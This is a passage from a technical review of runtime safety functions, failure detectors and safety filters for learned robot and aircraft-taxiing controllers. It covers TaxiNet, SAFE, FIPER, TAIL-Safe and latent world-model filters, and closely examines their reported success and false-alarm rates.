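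With the slowing fallback, the share of states from which the aircraft leaves the runway fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a 42% reduction. In the 2023 study, the same rule with the uncalibrated detector reduced it to 18.24%. The lower threshold may explain the improvement over 2023, but the researchers also changed how they computed the tube.

These percentages are shares of the state space, not frequencies of failure. They give equal weight to an aircraft on the centerline and one near the runway's edge pointing 25 degrees away from the centerline. A taxiing aircraft spends most of its time in states like the first, so TaxiNet would probably leave the runway in far fewer than a quarter of real runs. Estimating how often would require weighting each region by the probability of encountering it, as O'Brien and colleagues did for the robot arm. The percentages also include states that no fallback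 could rescue. In the 2023 study, which started from the same 25.75%, the range extended to 11 meters on either side of the centerline, so about 9% of the states were already off the runway.

Part of the reduction may also come from delaying failures rather than preventing them. At 25 images per second, an aircraft needs 20 seconds and 50 meters to stop if every image is flagged. After 10 seconds it is still moving at half its original speed. If the 10-second limit also applied to this comparison, an aircraft that slowed down and left the runway after 12 seconds would count as saved.

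An aircraft that stops on the runway is safe but has failed its task. The studies don't report how many runs ended in a stop, so the loss in task success is unknown. It could be large at San Francisco, where the detector flagged many safe images.

### Retraining on the same failures

The mined failures can also improve the controller. Chakraborty and colleagues took failure images from the Grant County tubes, labeled them with the aircraft's true position and heading, added them to TaxiNet's original training data and continued training the network on the combined set. The tube shrank by 20%. The network's average estimation error fell by 10% over 125 random runs on the Atlanta runway, although none of the new images came from there.

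This is about half the reduction that the slowing fallback achieved, but the retrained aircraft keeps its speed and has no false alarms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Retraining also made some states on the Atlanta runway unsafe. They had been safe under the original TaxiNet but now led off the runway. The researchers attribute this to forgetting, as Saunders and colleagues did with their Pong agents. They had already repeated the failure images in the data to give them enough weight, while trying to preserve the network's earlier abilities. The retrained aircraft also still failed where another runway joined from the right, which the added images did not show.

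A safety function does not change the controller's behavior in states where its trigger does not fire, so it cannot worsen performance there. It also works when developers cannot retrain the controller or lack the training data that retraining needs.

Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta (2021), in *Counterexample Guided RL Policy Refinement Using Bayesian Optimization*, considered adding a safety function and decided against it. They worked with policies for four standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. To find failures, they expressed each safety rule as a number that becomes negative when the policy breaks the rule. They used a statistical model to predict this number for untried conditions, such as a heavier pole, and ran the next test where the expected drop was largest. After each failure, the search excluded nearby conditions and continued. In 200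 tests per search, it found about 174 failures on the cart-pole task and about 40 each for a walking robot and the lander.

To repair the original policy, the researchers first train a second policy to act safely, starting from the states just before each failure. The original policy then learns to imitate it there, in small steps that keep it close to its old behavior. The researchers could instead have used the second policy as a safety function that takes over in dangerous states. They argue that the original policy would then never learn more rewarding ways around the danger, and that the combined behavior would differ more from the original, but they did not test this option.

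After the repair, the search found no failures in the cart-pole, walking and landing tasks. The results table lists 89 for the fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, although Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta write that none remained in any of the four. The small steps seem to matter, because walking policies trained from scratch still had 41 failures when the training data included both the known failures and ordinary runs, and 145 when it included only the failures. Finding no failures in another 200 tests doesn't prove that none exist, and the researchers acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee.

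Several other methods also try to repair a policy with as little change as necessary. *RADIUM* (2024) searches for repaired policies that handle the predicted failures and penalizes distance from the original. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses reachability analysis to train the controller, so the network learns safety from the start.

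Developers can combine policy repair with a safety function. *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a learned policy and a safety controller that takes over when it predicts danger. Frequent switching between the two reduces performance, so the method uses data from the controller's interventions to repair the policy, which then needs fewer of them. As with the robot arm, each retraining of TaxiNet would mean rebuilding the safety function, with a new tube, detector and threshold. Training the detector took about an hour and a half, so the tube would take up most of the rebuilding time.

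## Failure detectors for general-purpose robot policies

For the taxiing aircraft, researchers could map in advance which states led off the runway. No such map exists for a vision-language-action model, and a user may give it an instruction that nobody has tested. SAFE, a failure detector from 2025, learns from both successful and failed runs and applies what it has learned to new tasks. FIPER, also from 2025, learns only from successful runs and detects departures from them.

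Most failures in these studies are missed grasps, dropped objects or runs that reach the time limit, which are task failures rather than harmful ones. An alarm counts as false only if it occurs in a successful run.

### Learning from failed runs

Before a vision-language-action model outputs a motion, its last layer produces a long list of numbers, its internal features. *SAFE* (2025) feeds these to a small network that scores how likely the run is to fail. One version adds up the network's outputs over time:

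$$s_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \sigma\bigl(g(e_k)\bigr)$$

Here $e_k$ is the list of features at step $k$, $g$ is the small network, and $\sigma$ squeezes its output to between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score up in failed runs and down in successful ones. People have to label each run as a success or a failure, but they don't have to mark when a failure began.

Because the score can only grow, the threshold changes over time. The researchers set it by conformal prediction on successful runs, so that at most a chosen share of new successful runs should ever cross it. This limits false alarms, whereas the aircraft's calibration limited missed failures.

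The researchers tested the detector on three policies (OpenVLA, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST) in two simulated collections of household tasks, LIBERO and SimplerEnv, and on a real Franka arm. The arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or unfolding a cloth, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each. They kept some tasks out of training. The table gives the probability that the detector scores a failed run higher than a successful one, where 50% is no better than guessing.

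| Policy and setting | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 72.7% | 73.5% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | 90.1% | 80.4% |
| $\pi_0$, LIBERO | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| $\pi_0$, SimplerEnv | 89.5% | 84.8% |
| $\pi_0$-FAST, real arm | 86.8% | 64.2% |

The detector carried over well to unseen tasks in simulation. On the real arm it lost nearly 23 points, though it was still the best method tested there. The researchers suspect that the real tasks were more diverse and their failures had less in common. The good result on seen tasks suggests that the features contained signs of failure, but many were specific to a task.

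The false-alarm limit did not hold reliably on unseen tasks either. The rate was close to its target in two of the five settings and above it in the other three.

To measure lead time, annotators watched videos of failed runs and marked when they would have taken over. The detector often raised its alarm earlier. With $\pi_0$-FAST in LIBERO, it flagged 40% of failures after the first time step, when the arm had hardly moved. Such an early alarm may mean only that the task is hard. *EgoOddball* tested a score based only on how often each task failed in other runs. On 500 LIBERO runs released with SAFE, that score ranked failures correctly 84.3% of the time. In two failed runs shown from the real arm, the detector's alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper.

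### Learning from successes alone

Römer, Kobras and colleagues argue in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* that developers often cannot collect failures safely and could never collect every kind. Their detector, FIPER, computes two scores from successful runs.

The first measures how unfamiliar an observation is. It uses two networks: one has random, fixed weights, and the other learns to reproduce its outputs on observations from successful runs. The two networks' outputs differ more on unfamiliar observations, so the distance between them serves as the score.

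The second score measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. These policies can produce different actions from the same observation, so FIPER samples a batch of planned motions and computes their entropy, a measure of how scattered they are. Variance would be misleading because it can be high even when all the plans are good. If half the samples pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the variance is high, but the entropy stays fairly low because the samples form two tight groups.

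FIPER adds up each score over a window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums are too high:

$$\sum_{k \in W_O} o_k > \gamma^O_t \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{k \in W_A} a_k > \gamma^A_t$$

Here $o_k$ and $a_k$ are the unfamiliarity and entropy at step $k$, $W_O$ and $W_A$ are the two windows, and the thresholds $\gamma^O_t$ and $\gamma^A_t$ can change with time.

The tests covered five tasks, each with its own policy. Three were simulated (sorting blocks, stacking blocks and pushing a T-shaped object) and two were real (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). Römer and colleagues calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one. They changed object sizes, positions and similar details to cause failures. The table shows averages over the five tasks for two ways of setting the thresholds.

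| Alarm requires | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Average time of alarm (share of longest run) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores | Separate limit for each step | 92% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores | Conformal band for the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score | Separate limit for each step | 100% | 95% | 2% |
| Either score | Conformal band for the whole run | 98% | 82% | 8% |

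Römer and colleagues recommend the version in the first row, but their guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover it. A successful run can cross a limit at any of its many steps, so a low error rate at each step can add up to a high one over the run. The guarantee does cover the band, but the band's false-alarm rate of 16% is still above the target rates of 1% to 10%, probably because many test runs took place under changed conditions.

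FIPER and SAFE aren't comparable on these figures, because the policies, tasks and measures differ. FIPER also needs successful runs of every task it monitors, and a robot given a new instruction has none. *SAFE* tests a similar unfamiliarity score, adapted to learn from failures as well as successes. On unseen tasks with the real arm, that score ranked failures correctly only 45.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

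### How much a clock can explain

In many robot tests, a run stops as soon as the robot succeeds, while a failed run continues to the time limit. Any score that grows with time can then look like a failure detector. SAFE corrected for this in LIBERO by scoring every run of a task at the point where the shortest one ended.

*EgoOddball* checks for this problem with its simple clock, calibrated the same way as the detector. The clock matched or beat FIPER on four of its five tasks in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. On the T-pushing task, the clock scored 97.1% and FIPER scored 71.2%.

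FIPER raised alarms earlier than the clock did, and the clock was never significantly better on a measure that gives less credit for late alarms. But FIPER's early warnings were weak. Among runs still in progress at a quarter of the maximum time, its balanced accuracy was 54.7% for sorting, 60.1% for stacking, 53.3% for T-pushing and 66.9% for the pretzel. A clock scores exactly 50% here because all these runs have lasted equally long.

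A controlled test in the same study confirmed the cause. The researchers recorded 816 new runs of a fixed policy and changed only the rule for ending a run, which raised the clock's balanced accuracy from 50.0% to 96.5%. In another 1,248 runs, all of the same length, they added a camera-based score to a monitor that already used the robot's movements and commands. This improved the monitor's ranking of failures by 0.35 percentage points, short of the 2 points they had set in advance as a useful gain.

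### New failures and confident mistakes

A detector trained on failures can miss failures unlike those in its training data. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), a monitor on a real robot handling two cups caught all six failures on the second cup but none of the four on the first, because the four missed runs ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned. On a stove task, the best monitor caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the robot, with one false alarm in eight successful runs.

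A monitor that keeps learning can get better at handling new failures, but only after some have happened, which is too late if those early failures cause harm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested monitors on real-robot runs of four vision-language-action models. After a switch to a new task, a fixed monitor ranked failures correctly only 49% to 58% of the time. A monitor that kept learning from the outcomes of new runs did 6 to 16 points better overall, but no better in the first ten runs after the switch.

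A detector trained only on successes can catch a new kind of failure, but it may also flag harmless changes. Christopher Agia's dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a simulated task in which two robots close a box. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of runs. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked raised an alarm in every successful run.

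The dissertation's own detector, Sentinel, checks for inconsistent plans instead. The policy plans several steps ahead and replans before finishing them, so consecutive plans overlap. The score rises if the plans keep differing on the overlapping steps. With the changed boxes, this part of Sentinel caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in 7% of successful runs.

The consistency check is worse at detecting confident mistakes. A robot that steadily puts an object in the wrong place has consistent plans, and the check caught only 44% of such failures. Sentinel therefore adds a vision-language model that uses video to assess whether the task is progressing. Together they caught 93%, but the false alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. The added model took 14 seconds on average to respond, which may be acceptable for a stalled robot but not for one about to hit somebody.

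FIPER should have the same weakness. A confident mistake raises neither of its scores in a familiar scene and only the first in an unfamiliar one. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that raises an alarm when either of two checks fires. One detects erratic motion, and the other can catch failures that don't involve it. Each can therefore catch failures the other misses, but triggering on either check usually produces more false alarms.

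Checking a robot's commands for excessive speed does not reliably detect failures. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) studied a simulated two-armed robot that failed in 38% of runs. The number of speed violations ranked failures correctly 52% of the time, because the wrong movements looked physically normal. The frequency of direction reversals in the commands over the whole run ranked failures correctly 91% of the time.

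### Alarms that accumulate evidence

A single unusual reading is weak evidence of failure, so many detectors combine readings over time. Sentinel adds up the inconsistency from the start of the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit set from successful runs, which can catch a small but persistent problem. On a real chair-pushing task, this total alone caught 8 of 10 failures, with one false alarm in 10 successful runs. With the vision-language model added, Sentinel caught all 10 failures, again with one false alarm.

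But a total that never falls can also grow simply because a run lasts longer. When Römer and colleagues replaced their window with a sum over the whole run, accuracy could improve, but the alarms came much later. They concluded that the sum mainly distinguished failed runs by their length.

A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, lets old evidence fade. Gupta uses the form

$$S_t = \max\bigl(0,\; S_{t-1} + \mathbf{1}[p_t < \alpha] - \alpha\bigr)$$

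and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit. $p_t$ measures how ordinary the current action is compared with those in demonstrations, and the term $\mathbf{1}[p_t < \alpha]$ is 1 if the action is unusual and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$, an unusual action adds 0.95 and an ordinary one subtracts 0.05. It therefore takes 19 ordinary actions to cancel one unusual one, while four unusual actions in a row bring the total to 3.8. Gupta's experiments don't measure how early or how accurate this alarm is.

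*The Geometry of Flow-Matching Uncertainty* (2026) shows the delay in a real run. A pitcher slipped from the robot's gripper at around the 21st planned motion. The uncertainty score rose sharply, and the CUSUM alarm went off several motions later. That may be early enough for the robot to pick the pitcher up again, but not to keep it from falling.

Another option is to multiply the evidence from each step, as in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026). Each step contributes a factor whose expected value is at most 1 while the system behaves as assumed, so the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Small deviations build up if they persist, while an isolated spike has little lasting effect.

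### From an alarm to a finished task

The SAFE and FIPER experiments go no further than the alarm, so they don't show whether responding to it by stopping, asking a person for help or attempting a recovery would raise task success.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used a SAFE-style detector to trigger a stop and reset in simulation. The detector, whose false-alarm rate reached 26.5%, added about 0.5 resets per completed task to a baseline of roughly 0.3 without a monitor. With deliberately weakened policies, which failed more often, it reduced resets per completed task in three of six evaluations, by at most 0.04.

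The researchers also measured how long a failing run could still be saved. Of 66 failures by one policy, 14 contained a moment from which the policy would probably have succeeded by continuing, and 33 contained a moment from which a short scripted recovery would probably have worked. Where recovery was possible, the last such moment typically came at step 64 of 220. In failed runs, a monitor designed to detect lack of progress raised its alarms at step 133 on average.

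*VLA-Corrector* (2026) describes a detector that re-prompts the policy when a run appears to be failing. About 79% of its triggers were correct, and about three-quarters of the recovery attempts succeeded. On one simulated test set, overall success rose from 66.7% to about 73%.

The recovery also has to suit the failure. *ReCoVLA* (2026) trains a separate correction for each category of failure and uses it only when a vision-language model recognizes that category. For any other failure, the original policy continues unchanged, even if the alarm was correct. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* reports gains on the hammering task, but no clear effect from either the corrector or the retreat on the other three tasks. On one of those three, retreating may have caused failures in runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

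## A robot arm steered back into a learned safe set

SAFE and FIPER raise an alarm, and a person or another program has to decide how to respond. In *TAIL-Safe*, Ahmed and Begum (2026) describe a safety function for robot arms that also finds a better action. They provoked failures in a digital copy of the workspace and used them to learn where a fixed grasping policy succeeds. When the policy proposes an action outside that region, the safety function moves the action back inside.

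Ahmed and Begum define their safe set by task success. A run counts as unsafe if the arm picks up the wrong candy or misses its grasp, so most of the failures they show are task failures rather than harmful ones. A safety function defined this way should therefore raise task success if it works.

### Provoking failures in a digital copy

The robot is a Franka arm with a camera on its wrist. In one task it picks a particular candy out of a cluttered workspace, and in the other it moves an object into a bowl. For each task, the researchers guided the arm by hand through 45 demonstrations, trained a policy on them and did not change the policy afterwards.

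They built the digital copy from 100 photographs in about 20 minutes, using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small colored blobs and can render it from new angles. The copy includes a model of how the arm moves but no physics of contact or friction. In real runs, the copy tracks the objects as they move, and the policy receives images rendered from it.

In the copy, the researchers moved objects by up to 5 cm, turned them by up to 30 degrees, added random noise and pushed the policy toward situations where it was close to failing. They collected about 500 runs per task, and about 40% of them failed. Causing about 200 failures per task on the physical arm would have been slow and could have damaged it.

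### Three scores and the worst value to come

At every step, the system gives the situation three scores between 0 and 1:

- Visible: how close the object is to the center of the camera image.
- Recognizable: how closely the policy's internal features match those from the demonstrations.
- Graspable: how closely the gripper's position and angle after the proposed action would match a good grasp.

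A small network combines them into one number:

$$h(s,a) = \sum_i w_i(s)\,s_i(s,a) - \tau$$

Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the proposed action, $s_i$ the three scores, $w_i$ their weights and $\tau$ a learned threshold. A positive result means the task still looks achievable. The weights have to change during a run because the gripper hides the object as it closes on it. When the researchers kept the weights fixed and equal, the system classified all 152 successful runs in one test as unsafe.

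A good score now doesn't rule out a failure later, so the researchers trained a second network, $Q(s,a)$, to predict the worst score still to come. Its training targets run backward from the end of each recorded run:

$$y_t = \min\bigl(h(s_t,a_t),\; \gamma\, y_{t+1}\bigr)$$

The last target is +1 for a successful run and −1 for a failed one, and $\gamma$ is 0.99, so a failure 100 steps away still gives a target of about −0.37 or lower. The discount moves a negative value toward zero but never makes it positive, and the trigger fires whenever $Q$ is below zero. With Srinivasan and colleagues' safety critic, a failure only seven steps away could go undetected because the discount pushed the risk below the threshold.

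Like the tube for TaxiNet, the targets are calculated for the case where the same policy keeps choosing the actions, so a negative value doesn't mean a better controller would also fail.

### A slope for the correction to follow

When the trigger fires, the safety function changes the action in small steps:

$$a^{(k+1)} = \operatorname{Proj}\left(a^{(k)} + \eta\,\frac{\nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})}{\lVert \nabla_a Q(s,a^{(k)})\rVert}\right)$$

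The gradient $\nabla_a Q$ points in the direction that raises the value fastest, $\eta$ is the step size (0.05), and $\operatorname{Proj}$ keeps the action within the arm's limits. The correction stops when the value is no longer negative or after ten steps, and it took 2.3 steps on average.

A network can separate good actions from bad ones almost perfectly and still be useless for this purpose. If it gives every bad action about −1 and every good action about +1, it is flat nearly everywhere, and a flat function has no direction to follow. Ahmed and Begum therefore added a penalty during training:

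$$L_{\text{hill}} = \max\bigl(0,\; Q(s,a) - (1 - \alpha \lVert a - a^* \rVert)\bigr)$$

Here $a^*$ is an action from a successful run, $a$ is a nearby action and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the value should fall with distance. The penalty shapes the function into a hill with the successful action at the top. The researchers also limited the slope to 2.5, because sudden jumps in value would make the corrections erratic. They then tested each addition from 200 unsafe states:

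| Training | Average slope | Actions corrected | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither addition | 0.036 | 20% | 170 |
| Slope limit | 0.041 | 35% | 67 |
| Slope limit and hill | 0.802 | 100% | 2 |

This test allowed up to 200 steps of size 0.2, far more than the robot's ten steps of 0.05. Two of the larger steps cover the same distance as eight of the smaller ones, so the version with the hill should usually stay within the robot's limit, while the other two versions would not.

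With a slope of 0.8, ten steps on the robot raise the value $Q$ by only about 0.4. That is enough to bring an action from just below zero to above it, but not one at −0.9, so the trigger has to fire early. Ahmed and Begum also give a proof that each small step raises $Q$, but it assumes a limit on how fast the slope changes, and their training limits only the slope itself. Even if $Q$ were certain to rise, the movement might not be safer, and they call the gradient a heuristic because they have no model of the physics.

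*How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, 2025) identifies a similar problem in safety functions that work on compressed camera images. When a classifier defines failure, the value function saturates and jumps. The remedy is again to train for a smoother slope.

### From about 20% to 100%

The researchers compared the policy with and without the safety function, moving and turning the objects and starting the arm from unusual positions:

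| Task | Runs per condition | Success without | Success with | Recoveries per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy, simulated | 200 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.63 |
| Bowl, simulated | 200 | 23.3% | 100% | 0.70 |
| Candy, real | 50 | 25.0% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bowl, real | 50 | 20.0% | 100% | 0.85 |

Runs with the safety function were also shorter, averaging 74 to 81 steps instead of 92 to 95. The gain in success rate is far too large to be chance, but a true failure rate of several percent could also produce 50 successes in 50 runs.

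Some of the rates, however, don't correspond to a whole number of runs. A success rate of 25.0% in 50 runs would mean 12.5 successes, and 23.3% of 200 would mean 46.6. Those rates may come from a different number of runs, or from averages over groups of runs.

The simulated candy task also had surprisingly few recoveries. They averaged 0.63 per run, so at least 37% of the runs had none, and all of those runs succeeded. Without the safety function, only 20% of runs succeeded. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so the protected runs may have been easier, or the count may have left out some corrections.

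The warning time is unclear too. Ahmed and Begum give it as 8.2 steps (410 milliseconds) in one place and as 23 milliseconds in another. The arm receives a new command every 50 milliseconds, so a warning of 23 milliseconds would usually come too late to change anything.

They compared the function with other methods on 480 runs of the candy task. One method trained five copies of the policy and treated disagreement among them as a sign of danger. It rated an unsafe state as more dangerous than a safe one only 52.5% of the time, barely better than guessing, because the copies tended to agree on a wrong action. Bansal's group had seen the same thing in some states with five versions of TaxiNet.

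Another alternative was a learned barrier, a network of the same design trained only to tell safe states from unsafe ones. It ranked them correctly 98.7% of the time, but 97.4% of its slopes in the unsafe region were close to zero. Following those slopes corrected 6.9% of unsafe actions, compared with 100% for TAIL-Safe.

That last comparison probably overstates the gap. A correction counted as successful if "our oracle Q" gave the new action a positive value. If this oracle is TAIL-Safe's own function or a similar one, the test favored TAIL-Safe, which chose its corrections to increase that function, while the barrier used a different one. The flat slopes are better evidence that the barrier corrects poorly. Measuring task success on the robot with each method would settle the question, but Ahmed and Begum report it only for their own method.

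The current score $h$ ranked states as well as $Q$ did, at 99.9%, without using prediction. Prediction helped mainly in states that looked fine but came before a failure.

### Error rates per state and per run

In a test on 270 simulated runs, the function wrongly flagged 128 of 8,133 safe states, which Ahmed and Begum give as 1.58%. A run contains many states, and one alarm is enough to set off a correction. If the errors were independent, the share of safe 80-step runs with at least one false alarm would be

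$$1 - (1 - 0.0158)^{80} \approx 72\%$$

The errors are not independent, because neighboring states look almost the same and the function tends to get them all right or all wrong. The 128 false alarms could have come from anywhere between 2 and 128 of the 152 successful runs. The per-state rate is therefore consistent with a per-run rate anywhere from about 1% to 84%.

*Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, reports collisions both per time step and per run. With the safety function, a simulated arm was in collision in 0.5% of time steps, but 13.3% of runs had at least one collision. If each time step had independently had a 0.5% chance of collision, about 28% of runs of average length would have had one. The collisions were clustered, but the per-run rate was still more than 25 times the per-step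 rate.

Ahmed and Begum report that when each run was classified as a whole, no successful run was misclassified. The trigger must still have fired in at least one of these runs, since 128 safe states had negative values. They must therefore have classified runs by some other rule, such as an average over each run's states.

Scoring alarms state by state misses further false alarms. Of the 26,977 states in the test, 18,844 were labeled unsafe, although only 118 of the 270 runs failed. Even if every failed run had lasted 120 steps, the longest duration the researchers mention, those runs would contain only 14,160 states. At least 4,684 of the unsafe states must then belong to at least 40 runs that succeeded without help. An alarm in one of those states is scored as correct, although the run would have succeeded without it.

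The near-perfect detection rates may also be too high. The network that weights the three scores was trained on 270 runs, with 152 successes and 118 failures, the same counts as in the test. Ahmed and Begum's project page describes the test runs as held out, but the matching counts suggest that the network may have been tested on its training runs.

Frequent false alarms may not matter much for this robot, because a small change to one action doesn't stop the run, and every protected run still succeeded. As with O'Brien and colleagues' clipped goal, a mild intervention can make up for an imprecise trigger. If each alarm had stopped the arm instead, whether the robot was usable would have depended on the per-run false alarm rate.

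### What the copy gets wrong

The digital copy had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed on the real arm, probably because it lacks contact physics and a grasp can look right but still slip. A function trained on such runs learns to classify these grasps as safe, so it will miss the failures. But none of the 100 protected runs on the real arm failed, perhaps because the corrections usually kept the gripper away from borderline grasps.

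More realistic copies are possible. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) combines the same kind of rendering with a physical model of soft objects, fitted to videos of the objects being handled. *PolaRiS* (2025) reports that policies' results in its splatted scenes correlate strongly with their results on real robots, which an earlier simulator did not achieve for recent general-purpose policies. A strong correlation is enough for ranking policies, but a safety function also requires the copy to reproduce individual failures near the boundary correctly.

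Ahmed and Begum limit their claims to objects within 5 cm and 30 degrees of their demonstrated positions, in light that keeps them visible. The function's values are unreliable beyond that range. If the arm is far from its usual configurations, there is no safe region nearby to steer it into. The function nevertheless flagged every extreme scene the researchers tried, according to the project page. This is encouraging, but a few scenes can't show that it would flag others, and flagging a scene doesn't let the arm finish its task.

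### Safe sets learned inside a world model

A latent safety filter learns its safe set inside a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. The prediction takes place in a compressed version of the camera images, called the latent state. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used one to prevent harm that is hard to describe in equations, such as spilling candy from an open bag. They labeled images that showed a failure, trained a classifier $\ell$ on them and computed

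$$V(z) = \min\Bigl\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\Bigr\}$$

Here $z$ is the latent state, $z'$ is the state the world model predicts after action $a$, and $\ell$ is negative if a failure is visible. TAIL-Safe's value assumes that the policy continues, but this one assumes the best possible action at every step. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable whichever policy is in control, so one filter can protect many policies. If the proposed action would bring the value too close to zero, a separate safety policy takes over.

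In simulation, the arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The researchers compared their filter with a safety critic of the kind Srinivasan and colleagues used, in 50 runs each:

| Safety function | Success | Harmful failure | Task failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
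| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Tightening the critic's threshold prevented three more harmful failures but reduced successes by 30. The filter avoided that loss, though a fifth of its runs still ended in harm.

On a real arm, a deliberately poor policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 with it. In three of those four, only one piece fell out. A good policy spilled a single piece in 15 runs, both with and without the filter. The researchers counted only runs in which the arm had grasped the bag, so these tests don't measure task success.

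The same filter worked on bags of other colors but failed to prevent spills from two stiffer bags of a different brand. It probably failed because its predictions of how the bags would move did not carry over to the new brand, even though its image features did. Nakamura and colleagues note that a world model can predict unsafe outcomes only if its training data includes some, and that the filter has no formal guarantee because its learned parts can contain errors.

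A world model may also predict a good outcome where it has no data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) shows a prediction in which the robot appears to jump from a failure to a safe state. The paper proposes training several predictors and treating any state where they disagree as unsafe.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, found that the predictors can agree and all be wrong. In a simulated arm task with added timing errors, that filter had the fewest harmful failures, but it often stalled the arm and left the task unfinished. Their own method compares each prediction with what the cameras then show. The larger the recent errors, the wider the range of states it considers, and it uses the lowest value in that range:

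$$\bar V(\hat z) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat z \rVert \le q} V(z)$$

Here $\hat z$ is the predicted state and $q$ grows with the errors, up to a fixed limit. This method achieved the highest success rate under the timing errors, but it left more runs unfinished than before, partly because the policy had not learned to resume after an intervention. In 480 runs on a real arm that replayed recorded throws of a tomato into a trash can, it was the most robust method when the camera images arrived late. It rescued twice as many failing throws as the best alternative.

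How much a filter lowers task success also depends on what the latent state leaves out. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) studied a simulated ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. They calibrated each filter to let through about 2% of dangerous actions. One filter used the world model's latent state, and another used a separate network trained only to recognize danger.

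| | No filter | World model's latent state | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused | 0% | 30% | 16% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 72% |
| Runs that hit a wall | 37% | 1% | 6% |
| Runs that hit the block | 11% | 3% | 1% |

The world model's latent state had lost the information about the block, so the filter could not distinguish two scenes that differed only in the block's position. It had to refuse an action in both or allow it in both. The filter met the 2% target overall but allowed 15% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. Calibration moved the threshold but could not restore the missing information.

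TAIL-Safe and the basic latent filter also fix the definition of failure in advance. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a latent filter that takes an image of the situation to avoid as a runtime input, so a new constraint doesn't require a new filter.

### Small corrections before a takeover

Chen and Nan combined corrections like TAIL-Safe's with a fallback controller. Their safety function wraps a frozen policy and estimates the risk of a collision and a penalty for moving too close to an obstacle. It ignores actions that move away from the nearest obstacle. At moderate risk, it searches for a similar action and uses it only if the estimated collision risk falls by a set margin. A recovery controller takes over when the robot is very close to an obstacle and the risk is high.

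All the tests were simulated. The percentages show results without and with the safety function:

| Task | Success | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 94.0% → 94.3% | 58.7% → 29.0% |
| Large maze | 82.0% → 81.3% | 65.3% → 41.3% |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 100% → 100% | 70% → 0% |
| Arm moving an object over a wall | 90.0% → 95.3% | 94.0% → 13.3% |

For the wall task, Chen and Nan ran the arm with and without the safety function from identical starting states, in 150 pairs of runs. The safety function turned eight failures into successes and no successes into failures. Chen and Nan could not have seen these individual changes with two separate samples, like those used to test O'Brien and colleagues' clip. Success rose because the arm without the safety function sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out.

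An older method that only switches to a recovery controller did much worse on the same task. At its original threshold, collisions fell to 6% of runs but success fell to zero. With a looser threshold, success returned to 92%, but 97.3% of runs had a collision. Chen and Nan's recovery controller, used without the small corrections, kept success at 95.3%, but 28% of its 150 runs had a collision, compared with 13.3% for the full system. This recovery controller adds a correction to the policy's action instead of replacing it, which is probably why the arm could still finish the task.

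Two further tests changed conditions in the large maze without retraining the safety function. With an added wall, collisions fell from 70% to 44% of runs, about as large a reduction as in the original maze. When the researchers briefly forced the robot toward danger, collisions fell only from 78% to 66%. The safety function received exact distances to obstacles from the simulator, which a real robot would have to estimate. Both arm results come from a single training run, so another might give different numbers.

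Chen and Nan also warn that a safety function can spoil its own training data if it keeps learning while it intervenes, as theirs does. When it prevents a collision, the data then include a dangerous situation that ended harmlessly, and the risk estimate for similar situations may gradually fall. TAIL-Safe's function is fixed after training, so it avoids this problem but can't adapt when the workspace changes.

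## Collision filters for vision-language-action robots

A collision filter starts from a geometric model of a known hazard, whereas TAIL-Safe and the latent filters used failed runs to learn where harm begins. The collision filter locates an object the robot must not touch, puts a boundary around it and changes any motion that would cross the boundary. Like SafetyNet's collision check, it doesn't depend on tests of the policy, but it cannot help with failures that don't involve that object, such as a missed grasp.

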